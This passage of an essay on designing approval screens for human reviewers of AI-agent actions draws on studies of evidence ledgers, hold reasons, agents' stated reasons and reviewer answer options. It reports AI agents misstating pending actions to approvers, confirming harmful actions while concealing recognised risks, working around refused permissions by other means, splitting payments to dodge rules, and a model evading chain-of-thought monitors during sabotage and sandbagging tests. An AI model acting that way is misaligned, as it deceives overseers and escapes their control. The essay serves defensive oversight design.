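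That split is only a rough estimate. From the conventional prompt to the ledger, d′ rises by 0.52 (95 percent interval about −0.02 to 1.06) and c falls by 0.57 (about 0.30 to 0.84). These intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat each reviewer's 12 decisions as independent. The totals are therefore stronger evidence that reviewers became more willing to refuse than that they became better at telling requests apart. The comprehension scores make a real gain in understanding more plausible, because caution alone wouldn't raise them. Between the log and the ledger, d′ differs by only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

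More text can also make reviewers refuse more often without catching more errors, at least when the reviewers are AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's criteria. The evidence of the error was always visible, and the models caught nearly all errors with or without an account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation. But as this account grew longer and claimed more checks, the models rejected more correct recommendations. For the most affected model, wrong rejections rose from 58 to 96 percent. They fell sharply when each piece of evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

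Two of the five models, both from Anthropic, barely changed, and the results don't show how people would react. They do suggest that evidence should be linked to the item under review, as the ledger does by linking the raw rows to the attachment, because a reviewer who can't tell what the evidence refers to may refuse for that reason alone.

Benk and Miller's own experiment, which is relevant to the choice to leave the verdict out of the ledger, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change d′, a measure of how well people distinguished sets with a theme from sets without one, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying a theme was present. This shift was largest when the recommendation included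 an explanation. Participants who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation did not differ significantly from those without AI help.

An approval screen that labels an action "safe" might lower reviewers' standards in a similar way. But a word puzzle is very different from a payment, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test a version of the ledger that displayed a verdict.

### Faster checks and false confidence

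A well-organized screen can also make people more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged finished answers, whereas a reviewer decides on an action that hasn't happened yet, but both have to find errors in a record of an agent's work.

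The initial study used Magentic-UI's ordinary screen, which lists each step along with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log showed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

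Participants found the ordinary screen wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification.

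Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so these differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan but leave out the mistake the agent made while carrying it out.

The final study compared the ordinary screen with a new one based on the specification. The new screen marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the full record. Twelve new participants each checked two correct and two wrong answers on each screen.

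When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new screen and 72.9 percent with the ordinary one, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. Their published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers on each screen. If so, the new screen didn't help them catch more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came only from correct answers, two of which they wrongly rejected on the ordinary screen.

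Even so, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new screen, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The standardized effect was 0.85, which is conventionally large, but with so few people its interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have kept accuracy similar on the two screens.

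In the ledger experiment, by contrast, confidence matched performance slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which measures the gap between stated confidence and outcome, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). The two studies' results may differ because the teams made their summaries differently. Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers correct statements, based on system records and without a verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their requirement marks by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin's team suspects that these marks contributed to the false confidence. The tasks and participants also differed, so this explanation remains a guess, but it gives designers another reason not to build summaries from the agent's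 claims.

Access to evidence doesn't ensure that people use it well, either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. In a decision request, the file report.csv is closer to a silent defect than to a visible failure, such as an obvious error message.

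### What belongs on the first screen

These experiments support a first screen that shows the exact action, its combined consequence and the user's restriction quoted word for word. The description of the consequence should state what would happen, as in the ledger, and leave the judgment to the reviewer.

Gaps in the evidence and the agent's assumptions also belong in the decision request. Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted the screen to distinguish information the agent hadn't found from information that contradicted a requirement. For example, "no backup found" and "no backup exists" would call for different decisions.

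The complete log and the source documents can be one click away. Each claim on the first screen should link directly to the entry that supports it, because a reviewer sent to the beginning of a long log still has to search for that entry. But any fact that could decide the answer should appear on the first screen itself. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, when several screenshots supported one claim, some participants didn't look at them all, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

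A consequence that passes through several files may take more than one sentence to explain. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, which could show on the first screen that the agent selected raw rows, saved them in a working file, and built the attachment from that file. They haven't tested this, so it is unclear whether it would prevent the approvals that the ledger did not.

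A clear summary can hide an error in the record behind it. In a separate test with 120 violations of both kinds, the monitor raised an alert for 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. If the monitor misses the raw rows, they won't appear in the ledger, and report.csv will look like an ordinary attachment.

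The experiment with reviewers didn't test this situation, because none of its statements was deliberately wrong. Hossain and colleagues say that a study with wrong or incomplete summaries is a necessary next step. Until someone runs it, the drop in unsafe approvals applies only to correct summaries. The closest available evidence about incorrect summaries, the green check marks in the Magentic-UI study, is not reassuring.

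A summary of what the agent did can also leave out what it didn't do. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources, and they couldn't tell from a list of the pages it had visited. Similarly, an agent requesting approval for a payment might not have compared the account number with the supplier's records. A log of completed steps wouldn't show this, so the request has to list the expected checks and show which ones the agent didn't do.

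Some requests may not need a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor as a gate that blocked every action it judged a "violation" or "unknown". They ran two small language models through 120 malicious tasks each. Without the gate, the models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 tasks. With it, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.

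Blocking every unknown action prevented more legitimate tasks from being completed when records were incomplete, reducing the completion rate to 76.7 percent. Hossain and colleagues propose sending these actions to a reviewer, with the missing evidence named in the request. Software would refuse clear violations, and people would review the cases that the records can't settle. Reviewers would have the least information from the ledger in those cases, and the experiment didn't measure how well people judge them.

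## What reasons should the request give, and can they be believed?

When a request goes to a reviewer because the records aren't enough to decide it, the reviewer needs to know what is unresolved. They can learn this from the hold reason, which is the rule or signal that made the gate stop the action. A request may also include the agent's reason, which is its own explanation of why it proposed the action. If the reviewer sees only the agent's reason, they see only the case for approval.

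### What the agent's reason leaves out

Suppose a gate stops an agent's €4,800 payment to a supplier because the company has never sent money to the receiving account. The agent gives this reason for paying: "Invoice 2291 is due today, and paying late adds a 2 percent fee." Both statements are true, but neither would lead the reviewer to look at the account number, and the due date gives the reviewer a reason to decide quickly.

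Even an honest agent can give the same reason for a safe payment and an unsafe one. It proposes a payment because something in its context supports making it, so it can give a reason for almost anything it proposes, including a payment prompted by a fraudulent email.

A useful hold reason includes the rule, the value that triggered it, and what would have let the action pass. For the invoice, it could read: "Payments to new accounts need approval. This account number came from an email received today, and the company has never paid it. A payment to the account in the supplier's record would not have needed approval." From this, the reviewer knows what to check and where to look, which would not be clear from "Flagged as high risk".

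Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a gate called ASU that stops actions under rules of this kind. The rules in the table are based on theirs, and the other two columns give invented examples of what a hold reason could add:

| Rule | Value that triggered it | What would have let the action pass |
|---|---|---|
| New recipients need approval | No earlier message to this address | An address the user has written to before |
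| Large payments need approval | $950, with a limit of $500 | A payment within the limit |
| Spending above $200 in ten minutes needs approval | This $20 payment brings the total to $210 | A total of $200 or less |
| Deletions need approval | 12 files | Nothing, because the rule covers every deletion |

The $20 payment shows why the value matters. On its own, it looks too small to need review, and a reviewer who didn't know the total would probably approve it.

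Some of these values may come from the agent. ASU can hold an action because no user prompted it, but the gate relies solely on the agent for that information, so the approval card marks it as the agent's claim. When a gate uses a model to estimate risk, the reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.83 what to check. If the model can't identify a specific concern, the request should at least make that clear.

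Telling the agent what would have let the action pass could help it get around the rule, for example by splitting a large payment into small ones. The gate can show the reviewer the full reason for the hold without passing it back to the agent. Kodathala's earlier system kept its policy where the agent couldn't read it.

A hold reason could also make reviewers too cautious. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues can't show whether it does, because its screens showed no verdict. Stating what would have let the action pass may help, because it shows reviewers how narrow the concern is.

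### An older dispute about explanations

Before language-model agents were common, researchers were already arguing about whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two involved judging whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative, and the third involved answering logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words, while the logic questions came with a written argument of at most two sentences, which is closer to the reason an agent would give.

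Bansal and colleagues chose the examples so that the system was about as accurate as an unaided person. Earlier studies had used systems that were much more accurate than people, so participants could improve just by agreeing more often. With equal accuracy, an explanation could improve people's decisions only by helping them recognize when the system was wrong.

Adding an explanation to the recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time without the explanation and 88 percent of the time with it. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5 percent when the system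 was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned to trust it less.

They also tried showing participants arguments for the two most likely answers. When the system's confidence was low, participants who saw both arguments accepted its recommendation less often than those who saw only the argument for that recommendation. Seeing both didn't significantly improve accuracy, but the drop in agreement gives some support for showing the reason for a hold next to the agent's reason, since reviewers would then see an argument on each side.

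In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes too much effort. They tested this with 731 people in five experiments. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested one. In some conditions, the screen highlighted the path to the suggested exit.

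The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than a suggestion without an explanation, because participants had to trace them through the maze. The 15 people who saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong suggestions. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

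The two sets of results are compatible. Checking highlighted words in a beer review takes about as much effort as reading the review, so Vasconcelos's theory predicts little benefit there. But in the maze experiments, the explanation for a wrong suggestion always showed the error, because the path went through a wall. Decision requests lack this feature. Careful reading of "Invoice 2291 is due today" would never reveal the wrong account number, because the statement itself contains no error.

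### What happened with language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) studied the same question using text written by language models. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

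| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was correct | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with wrong answers was high in every row, and the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, as Bansal's had. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When an answer had both an explanation and sources, agreement with wrong answers was almost as high as when it had neither, so the explanation canceled most of the sources' benefit.

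Of the 308 participants, 189 also never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible.

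Kodathala and colleagues ran a test that was closer to an approval screen than trivia questions are, but their reviewers were language models instead of people. They showed 15 models a mix of harmful and harmless requests in three forms: the agent's description alone; a card that the gate had built from the actual call, with the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted; and the same card without the explanation.

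The models refused 30 percent of the harmful requests when given only the agent's description, and 98 percent when given the card. In one case, the agent's description left out a recipient the user had never asked for. All 15 models approved the request based on the description, but refused it when given the card, which named the recipient.

The card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests, up from none with the description alone. Most of these refusals occurred because the test materials contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Kodathala and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been about 2 percent without these refusals. The large gain in caught attacks appears real, but it came from showing the models what the agent was about to do. The agent's explanation had little effect, since removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

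### Is the stated reason the real one?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. A model generates its reason for an action as text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the process that produced the action. Kim and colleagues note that a language model's explanation typically gives evidence for its answer, which may differ from how the model reached that answer.

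An agent's reason can also leave out a doubt the agent has already expressed. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where a fact about a person made an action harmful. The agents often recognized the harm, both when asked about it and in their own reasoning, but confirmed the action anyway. One wrote that it had found "a potential safety issue", confirmed the action, and then reported success without telling the user about the issue. In 98.8 percent of the harmful runs without a written thinking step, the agents didn't mention the relevant fact before confirming.

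A reviewer who reads only the reason attached to a request would therefore miss some objections that the agent could have supplied. A gate could separately ask the agent for objections to the action and show the answer in the request. The result from *SEAM* makes this worth trying, though an empty answer would be weak evidence that there are no objections.

The reviewer, or a second model, could also read the agent's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. These notes might reveal more than a reason written for an audience, but recent evidence suggests that they are becoming less useful for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra evaded OpenAI's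 monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks and while deliberately performing below its ability.

OpenAI obtained these results mostly by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do under pressure but are weak evidence of how often it would evade monitoring in ordinary use. Astra's overall behavior improved, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

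The decline went beyond how a model responds to such instructions. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard evaluations also found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. Astra may misbehave less often but leave fewer written clues when it does. A reviewer therefore can't treat the absence of suspicious thoughts as evidence that an action is safe, and a two-sentence reason written for the reviewer provides even less information.

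For most requests, the truth of the agent's claims matters more than its motive. A reviewer can check whether an invoice is due today, but not whether the due date really caused the agent to propose the payment. A true claim is useful even if the agent had some other reason for acting, and a sincere agent can still be wrong about the account. Kodathala and colleagues cite reports from practice of agents misstating pending actions to the people approving them. Comparing the agent's description with the actual call would expose such misstatements, whatever their cause.

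### How far the evidence on persuasion carries over

An unreliable reason does more damage if it is convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional fundraisers, in four experiments involving 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the comparison with elite debaters, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

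In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

Neither number measures how much an agent's reason would raise approvals. The conversations about policies lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the persuader could respond to each objection, whereas Hossain's reviewers typically decided in well under a minute. Hackenburg's AI systems also had instructions to persuade, which an agent filling in a request normally lacks unless someone has planted them in an email or web page. A reviewer deciding on a payment can also check a claim against the supplier's records, but nobody can settle whether a policy is good by checking a record.

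For approval screens, why the AI systems succeeded matters more than by how much. The systems averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to replies of about 50 words and made it wait as long as a human writer, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports keeping the agent's stated reason short, but a short reason can still sway the approver, since the coached debaters were still persuasive.

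Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false. A reviewer who judges the agent's reason only by how it reads may be no better at spotting false claims. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Such slow fading would do little to protect approvals, because a payment may leave the account within seconds.

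### Leave the reason out, label it, or link it

The simplest protection is to leave the agent's reason out of the request. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer with a program written to believe any explanation the agent gave. Attacks in which the agent lied about its action succeeded 54 percent of the time when the reviewer saw both the gate's card and the agent's explanation, and 5 percent when it saw only the card. The result shows how much an explanation could mislead a trusting reviewer, but not how common such reviewers are. Removing the explanation might make as little difference for a person who reads the facts first as it did for the 15 language models.

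If the request leaves out the agent's reason, the reviewer may not notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose a customer accidentally orders the same lamp twice and asks a shop's agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent proposes to cancel order 124. The order exists, belongs to the customer, and contains a lamp, so the facts look fine. But the agent's reason is that order 124 is "the more expensive of her two open orders." From this, a reviewer would see that the agent chose by price and never checked which order was the duplicate, which no system record would show.

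Kim's experiment supports this argument to some extent. Some of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, and Kim and colleagues hadn't assigned them at random, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. Most people still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, so a reason can help people notice a mistake but doesn't reliably stop them from accepting it.

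The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, so there is a good case for showing the agent's interpretation of the task in some form.

A label such as "unverified" keeps the information and warns the reviewer about it. ASU labels the explanation this way and keeps it collapsed, so the reviewer sees the facts before choosing to open it. But a label alone may not change much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies shifted readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who were told that an AI system or a person had written the message, 94.6 percent believed the label, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate people thought the message was. "Unverified" might work better than "AI-generated"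 because it makes clear that nobody has checked the claims, but the experiment didn't test that wording.

The evidence is more favorable to linking each claim to a record, because this makes checking cheaper. In Kim's experiment, adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8 to 76.9 percent without reducing agreement with correct ones. That is a modest gain, and so few people opened the sources that a decision request shouldn't depend on a click. It can show what the record contains right beside the claim:

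| Agent's claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Invoice 2291 is due today | Due date on the invoice: today |
| Paying late adds a 2 percent fee | No such term in the supplier's contract |
| The supplier has changed its bank account | No change in the supplier's record; the new number appears only in today's email |

Software should choose the records, as it does for the linked evidence in the Cumulative Consent Ledger. If the agent chose them, it could pick genuine documents that have nothing to do with the risk. Claims without a matching record should stay visible, with a note that none was found, because the missing record may be the most important thing in the request.

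Even with links, the agent decides which claims to make. If it mentions only the due date, the reviewer will find that the date matches the records and may become more confident in a payment to the wrong account. The green check marks in the Magentic-UI study may have had a similar effect. The hold reason should therefore come first, so that the reviewer sees the new account number before the deadline.

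The request form can also limit what the agent writes. It could ask how the agent understood the task, why it chose this target and what it assumed, rather than asking it to justify the action. Those answers are the most likely to reveal a misunderstanding, and they leave the agent less room to argue about urgency and savings. For the duplicate lamp, the answer "I assumed that the more expensive order was the duplicate" would give the reviewer enough reason to stop the cancellation.

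## Which answers should the reviewer be able to give?

When the shop employee reads that the agent identified the more expensive lamp order as the duplicate, he can find the right order to cancel in a few seconds. But if the screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", he can't tell the agent what he found. The agent learns that it may not cancel order 124 but not why, so it may propose the same cancellation again, or give up and leave both lamps on their way to the customer.

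### What each answer makes the system do

Cloudflare's sample audit table has room for two decisions, and LangChain's component accepts four answers. The eight answers below cover more of what a reviewer might want to do about the €4,800 payment to an unknown account:

| Answer | What the system does next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Releases this call with these arguments; the approval is then used up | Pay invoice 2291 to the new account |
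| Approve with limits | Releases this call, and later ones that stay within the limits | Allow payments to this account up to €5,000 in total today |
| Edit the arguments | Checks the altered call against the rules and releases it in place of the original | Use the account number in the supplier's record |
| Refuse this action | Drops the call; the agent may propose something else | Don't make this payment |
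| Refuse the approach | Drops the call and blocks other ways of doing the same thing | Don't pay this account by any route |
| Ask for more information | Keeps the action on hold until the answer arrives | Who confirmed the new account number? |
| Pass to someone else | Keeps the action on hold and sends the request to another reviewer | Ask the person who manages supplier records |
| Stop the task | Drops the call and ends the run | Make no more payments today |

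A limited approval can easily be too broad. OpenAI's software lets an application apply one decision to every later call of the same tool in that run. For a payment tool, that would include payments of any amount to any account. A safer limit specifies the recipient, the total and the end time. The gate has to record how much the agent has spent, because the agent may lose track.

An edit produces a call that the gate hasn't checked yet, and a corrected amount may break a rule that the original didn't. The agent also has to be told about the change, or it may tell the supplier that €4,800 is on its way after the reviewer has cut the payment to €3,000.

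The number already in the form may influence the reviewer's correction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts adjusted their estimates toward an AI system's number, whether this made the estimates more or less accurate, and that the effect grew under time pressure. A reviewer who starts from the agent's €4,800 may likewise correct it too little. Showing the invoice total beside the field would give him a second number to start from.

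When the reviewer asks for more information, software should answer questions about the records. Only the agent can say what it assumed, and its answer should be labeled "unverified" like its other claims. If the reviewer passes the request to someone else, the system should include his question so that the next person knows what he doubted. Stopping the task doesn't undo the steps that have already run, so the system should list them to show what is left to do, such as paying the last two of five invoices.

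Some people would rather do the job themselves. When an agent asks to delete a file, one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks why and, if the reason holds up, prefers to delete it himself. This counts as a refusal at the gate, but the agent needs to be told that the file will soon be gone and that it should wait for confirmation before continuing.

### Why half agreement tends to become approval

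Suppose the reviewer agrees that the company owes the supplier €4,800 but has doubts about the bank account. "Approve" pays the bill but also accepts the account, while "Refuse" protects the money but leaves the bill unpaid. Neither button matches what he thinks, so he has to choose the one he objects to less.

The reviewer has several reasons to approve despite his doubt. Refusing stalls the task immediately and will probably lead to another request from the agent, whereas any harm from approving is uncertain and would come later. He also agrees with most of what the agent wants to do, and only approval gets any of it done. If the screen also offered "edit" or "ask for more information", he could act on his doubt without giving up the payment.

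This argument is based on incentives, and the experiments on approval screens don't settle it. Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the screen, so their results can't show what additional answers would do. Incentives can also favor refusal, since a reviewer who expects blame for a bad payment, but none for a late one, may refuse whatever he half agrees with. Additional answers have drawbacks too, since reviewers have to learn them and can use "ask for more information" to put off a decision they could make now. It seems sensible to keep "approve once", "refuse", "edit" and "ask" in view and put the rest one click away.

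### A refusal needs a reason

When a step fails, agents look for another way, which is often what their users want. This becomes a problem when the step failed because a person refused permission. The practitioner who prefers to delete files himself once refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on by other means, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish a ban on reading the password file from a ban on any action that requires the password.

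A reason tells the agent which kind of refusal it has received. Four short options would cover most cases:

- "Wrong target" invites a corrected proposal, such as canceling the other lamp order.
- "Not now" means that the agent may ask again once something has changed, for example after the supplier has confirmed the account.
- "Not allowed" rules out the action however the agent carries it out.
- "Not what I asked for" sends the agent back to the user's instruction.

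A free-text field can hold the details. The reviewer should describe what was wrong with this proposal and leave out the thresholds in the company's rules, so that the agent can't use them to get around review.

The reason can guide the agent, but it is only text in the model's context, and the model may not follow it. To refuse an approach, the gate has to turn the answer into a temporary rule, such as blocking every payment to that account number for the rest of the task. This works when the reviewer can name the account, file or recipient. An answer like "Stop trying to get around the login page" is much harder to turn into a rule, so the gate may only be able to enforce it by stopping the task.

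### Alternative actions are a separate list

The eight answers, such as "refuse", are what the reviewer can do with a request. Alternative actions, such as "pay the account in the supplier's record", are other ways to handle the invoice. If a request shows both in one row of buttons, the reviewer may not notice that clicking an alternative authorizes a new action. That action needs its own exact arguments, and the gate has to check it like any other.

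Each alternative also needs its own consequence and cost. If the request describes only what the proposed payment would achieve, the reviewer has to guess at everything else, and the agent's remark about a late fee may be all he has to go on. For the invoice, the list could look like this:

| Action | Consequence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the new account now (proposed) | The supplier gets the money today if the account is genuine | Up to €4,800 lost if it isn't |
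| Pay the account on record now | The supplier gets the money if that account is still open | A delay if the bank returns the payment |
| Phone the supplier, then decide | Somebody confirms the account number before any money moves | A few minutes of work; the payment may go out tomorrow |
| Do nothing today | The invoice becomes overdue | No late fee in the contract; the agent claims 2 percent |

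The list should include doing nothing because that is what happens after a plain refusal. If the request doesn't state the consequences, doing nothing may seem harmless or alarming, depending on the reviewer's mood. Here waiting is the better choice even if the agent is right about the fee, which would be 2 percent of €4,800, or €96. If a one-day delay would settle whether the account is genuine, and a payment to a fraudster couldn't be recovered, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 2 percent. For other actions, refusing can be the riskier choice. A server that has run out of disk space may go down within the hour if nobody deletes anything, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will assume that refusing is safe.

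### One recommended plan or several

An experiment with 30 professional airline pilots shows how a single proposal can both help and mislead the same people. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), the pilots handled four simulated flights that ran into bad weather. Ten pilots sketched new routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a computer-suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

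In the first case, the suggested route was reasonable but passed close to a storm. Nine of ten pilots in each group with computer suggestions took it, compared with two of the ten who only sketched. Six of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm. Drawing the route leg by leg had made them look closely at where it passed near the storm and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. In the second case, suggestions helped. Four sketchers flew south around the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel, while 19 of the 20 pilots with suggestions went north.

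The third case was designed to mislead: the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas. One sketcher chose that route, as did three pilots who could ask for suggestions and four who saw one automatically. With groups of ten, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, calculated separately from the published counts, gives a p of about 0.30). The pilots' spoken thoughts are more informative. Nine of the ten in the automatic group examined more than one kind of route in detail, so they weren't blindly obeying. Several drew a western route, rejected it because of turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's plan without holding it to the same standard. One later said he would have preferred the western route.

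Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of the storm and the best one south of it. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown and miss a better one. They want pilots to keep the tools for drawing their own routes.

Recent experiments support both the suggestion and the warning. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored every possible move, and the player could choose only among moves that scored close to the best one. The researchers could adjust how close, leaving the player anywhere from one move to all of them. With a well-chosen setting, players did about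 30 percent better than people playing alone and over 2 percent better than the AI agent playing its own top choice. But the AI agent was far better at the game than unaided players, so the moves it left out were usually bad, and nobody was trying to plant a bad move on the list.

Listing several options still steers people toward those options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied clinicians planning treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When an AI system listed several options to consider, clinicians chose a listed plan 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for clinicians without the list. The list raised the share from 29.7 to 57.2 percent when the listed plans were good, and from 1.8 to 17.8 percent when they were poor. Other clinicians received a list of options to avoid.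 When that list wrongly included a good plan, the share who chose the plan fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

### Evidence for each option

A list can also leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that a recommendation with an explanation works as persuasion, since it gives the reasons for one option and against the others. He proposes tools that rule out unlikely options and then give evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine. In his example, a tool for skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. For one of the three, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against.

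Miller's position paper has no experiment of its own, but it draws on a study of trainee anesthesiologists that is relevant to approval screens. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A reviewer is in a similar position because the agent has already supplied the early idea. One good piece of evidence against the payment may therefore help the reviewer more than a fifth alternative.

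Miller expects his approach to take more effort and recommends it for infrequent decisions with a lot at stake. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. That is roughly what happened in Kornowicz (2024), *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some saw a recommendation, some saw evidence for and against, some saw both, and some could open the evidence by clicking. The last group, which represented Miller's approach, did no better than the others, and participants used the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz also describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues on house prices, in which the approach improved decisions without slowing them down. Le's participants saw some of the evidence without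 clicking. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but the contrast is another reason not to hide evidence behind a click.

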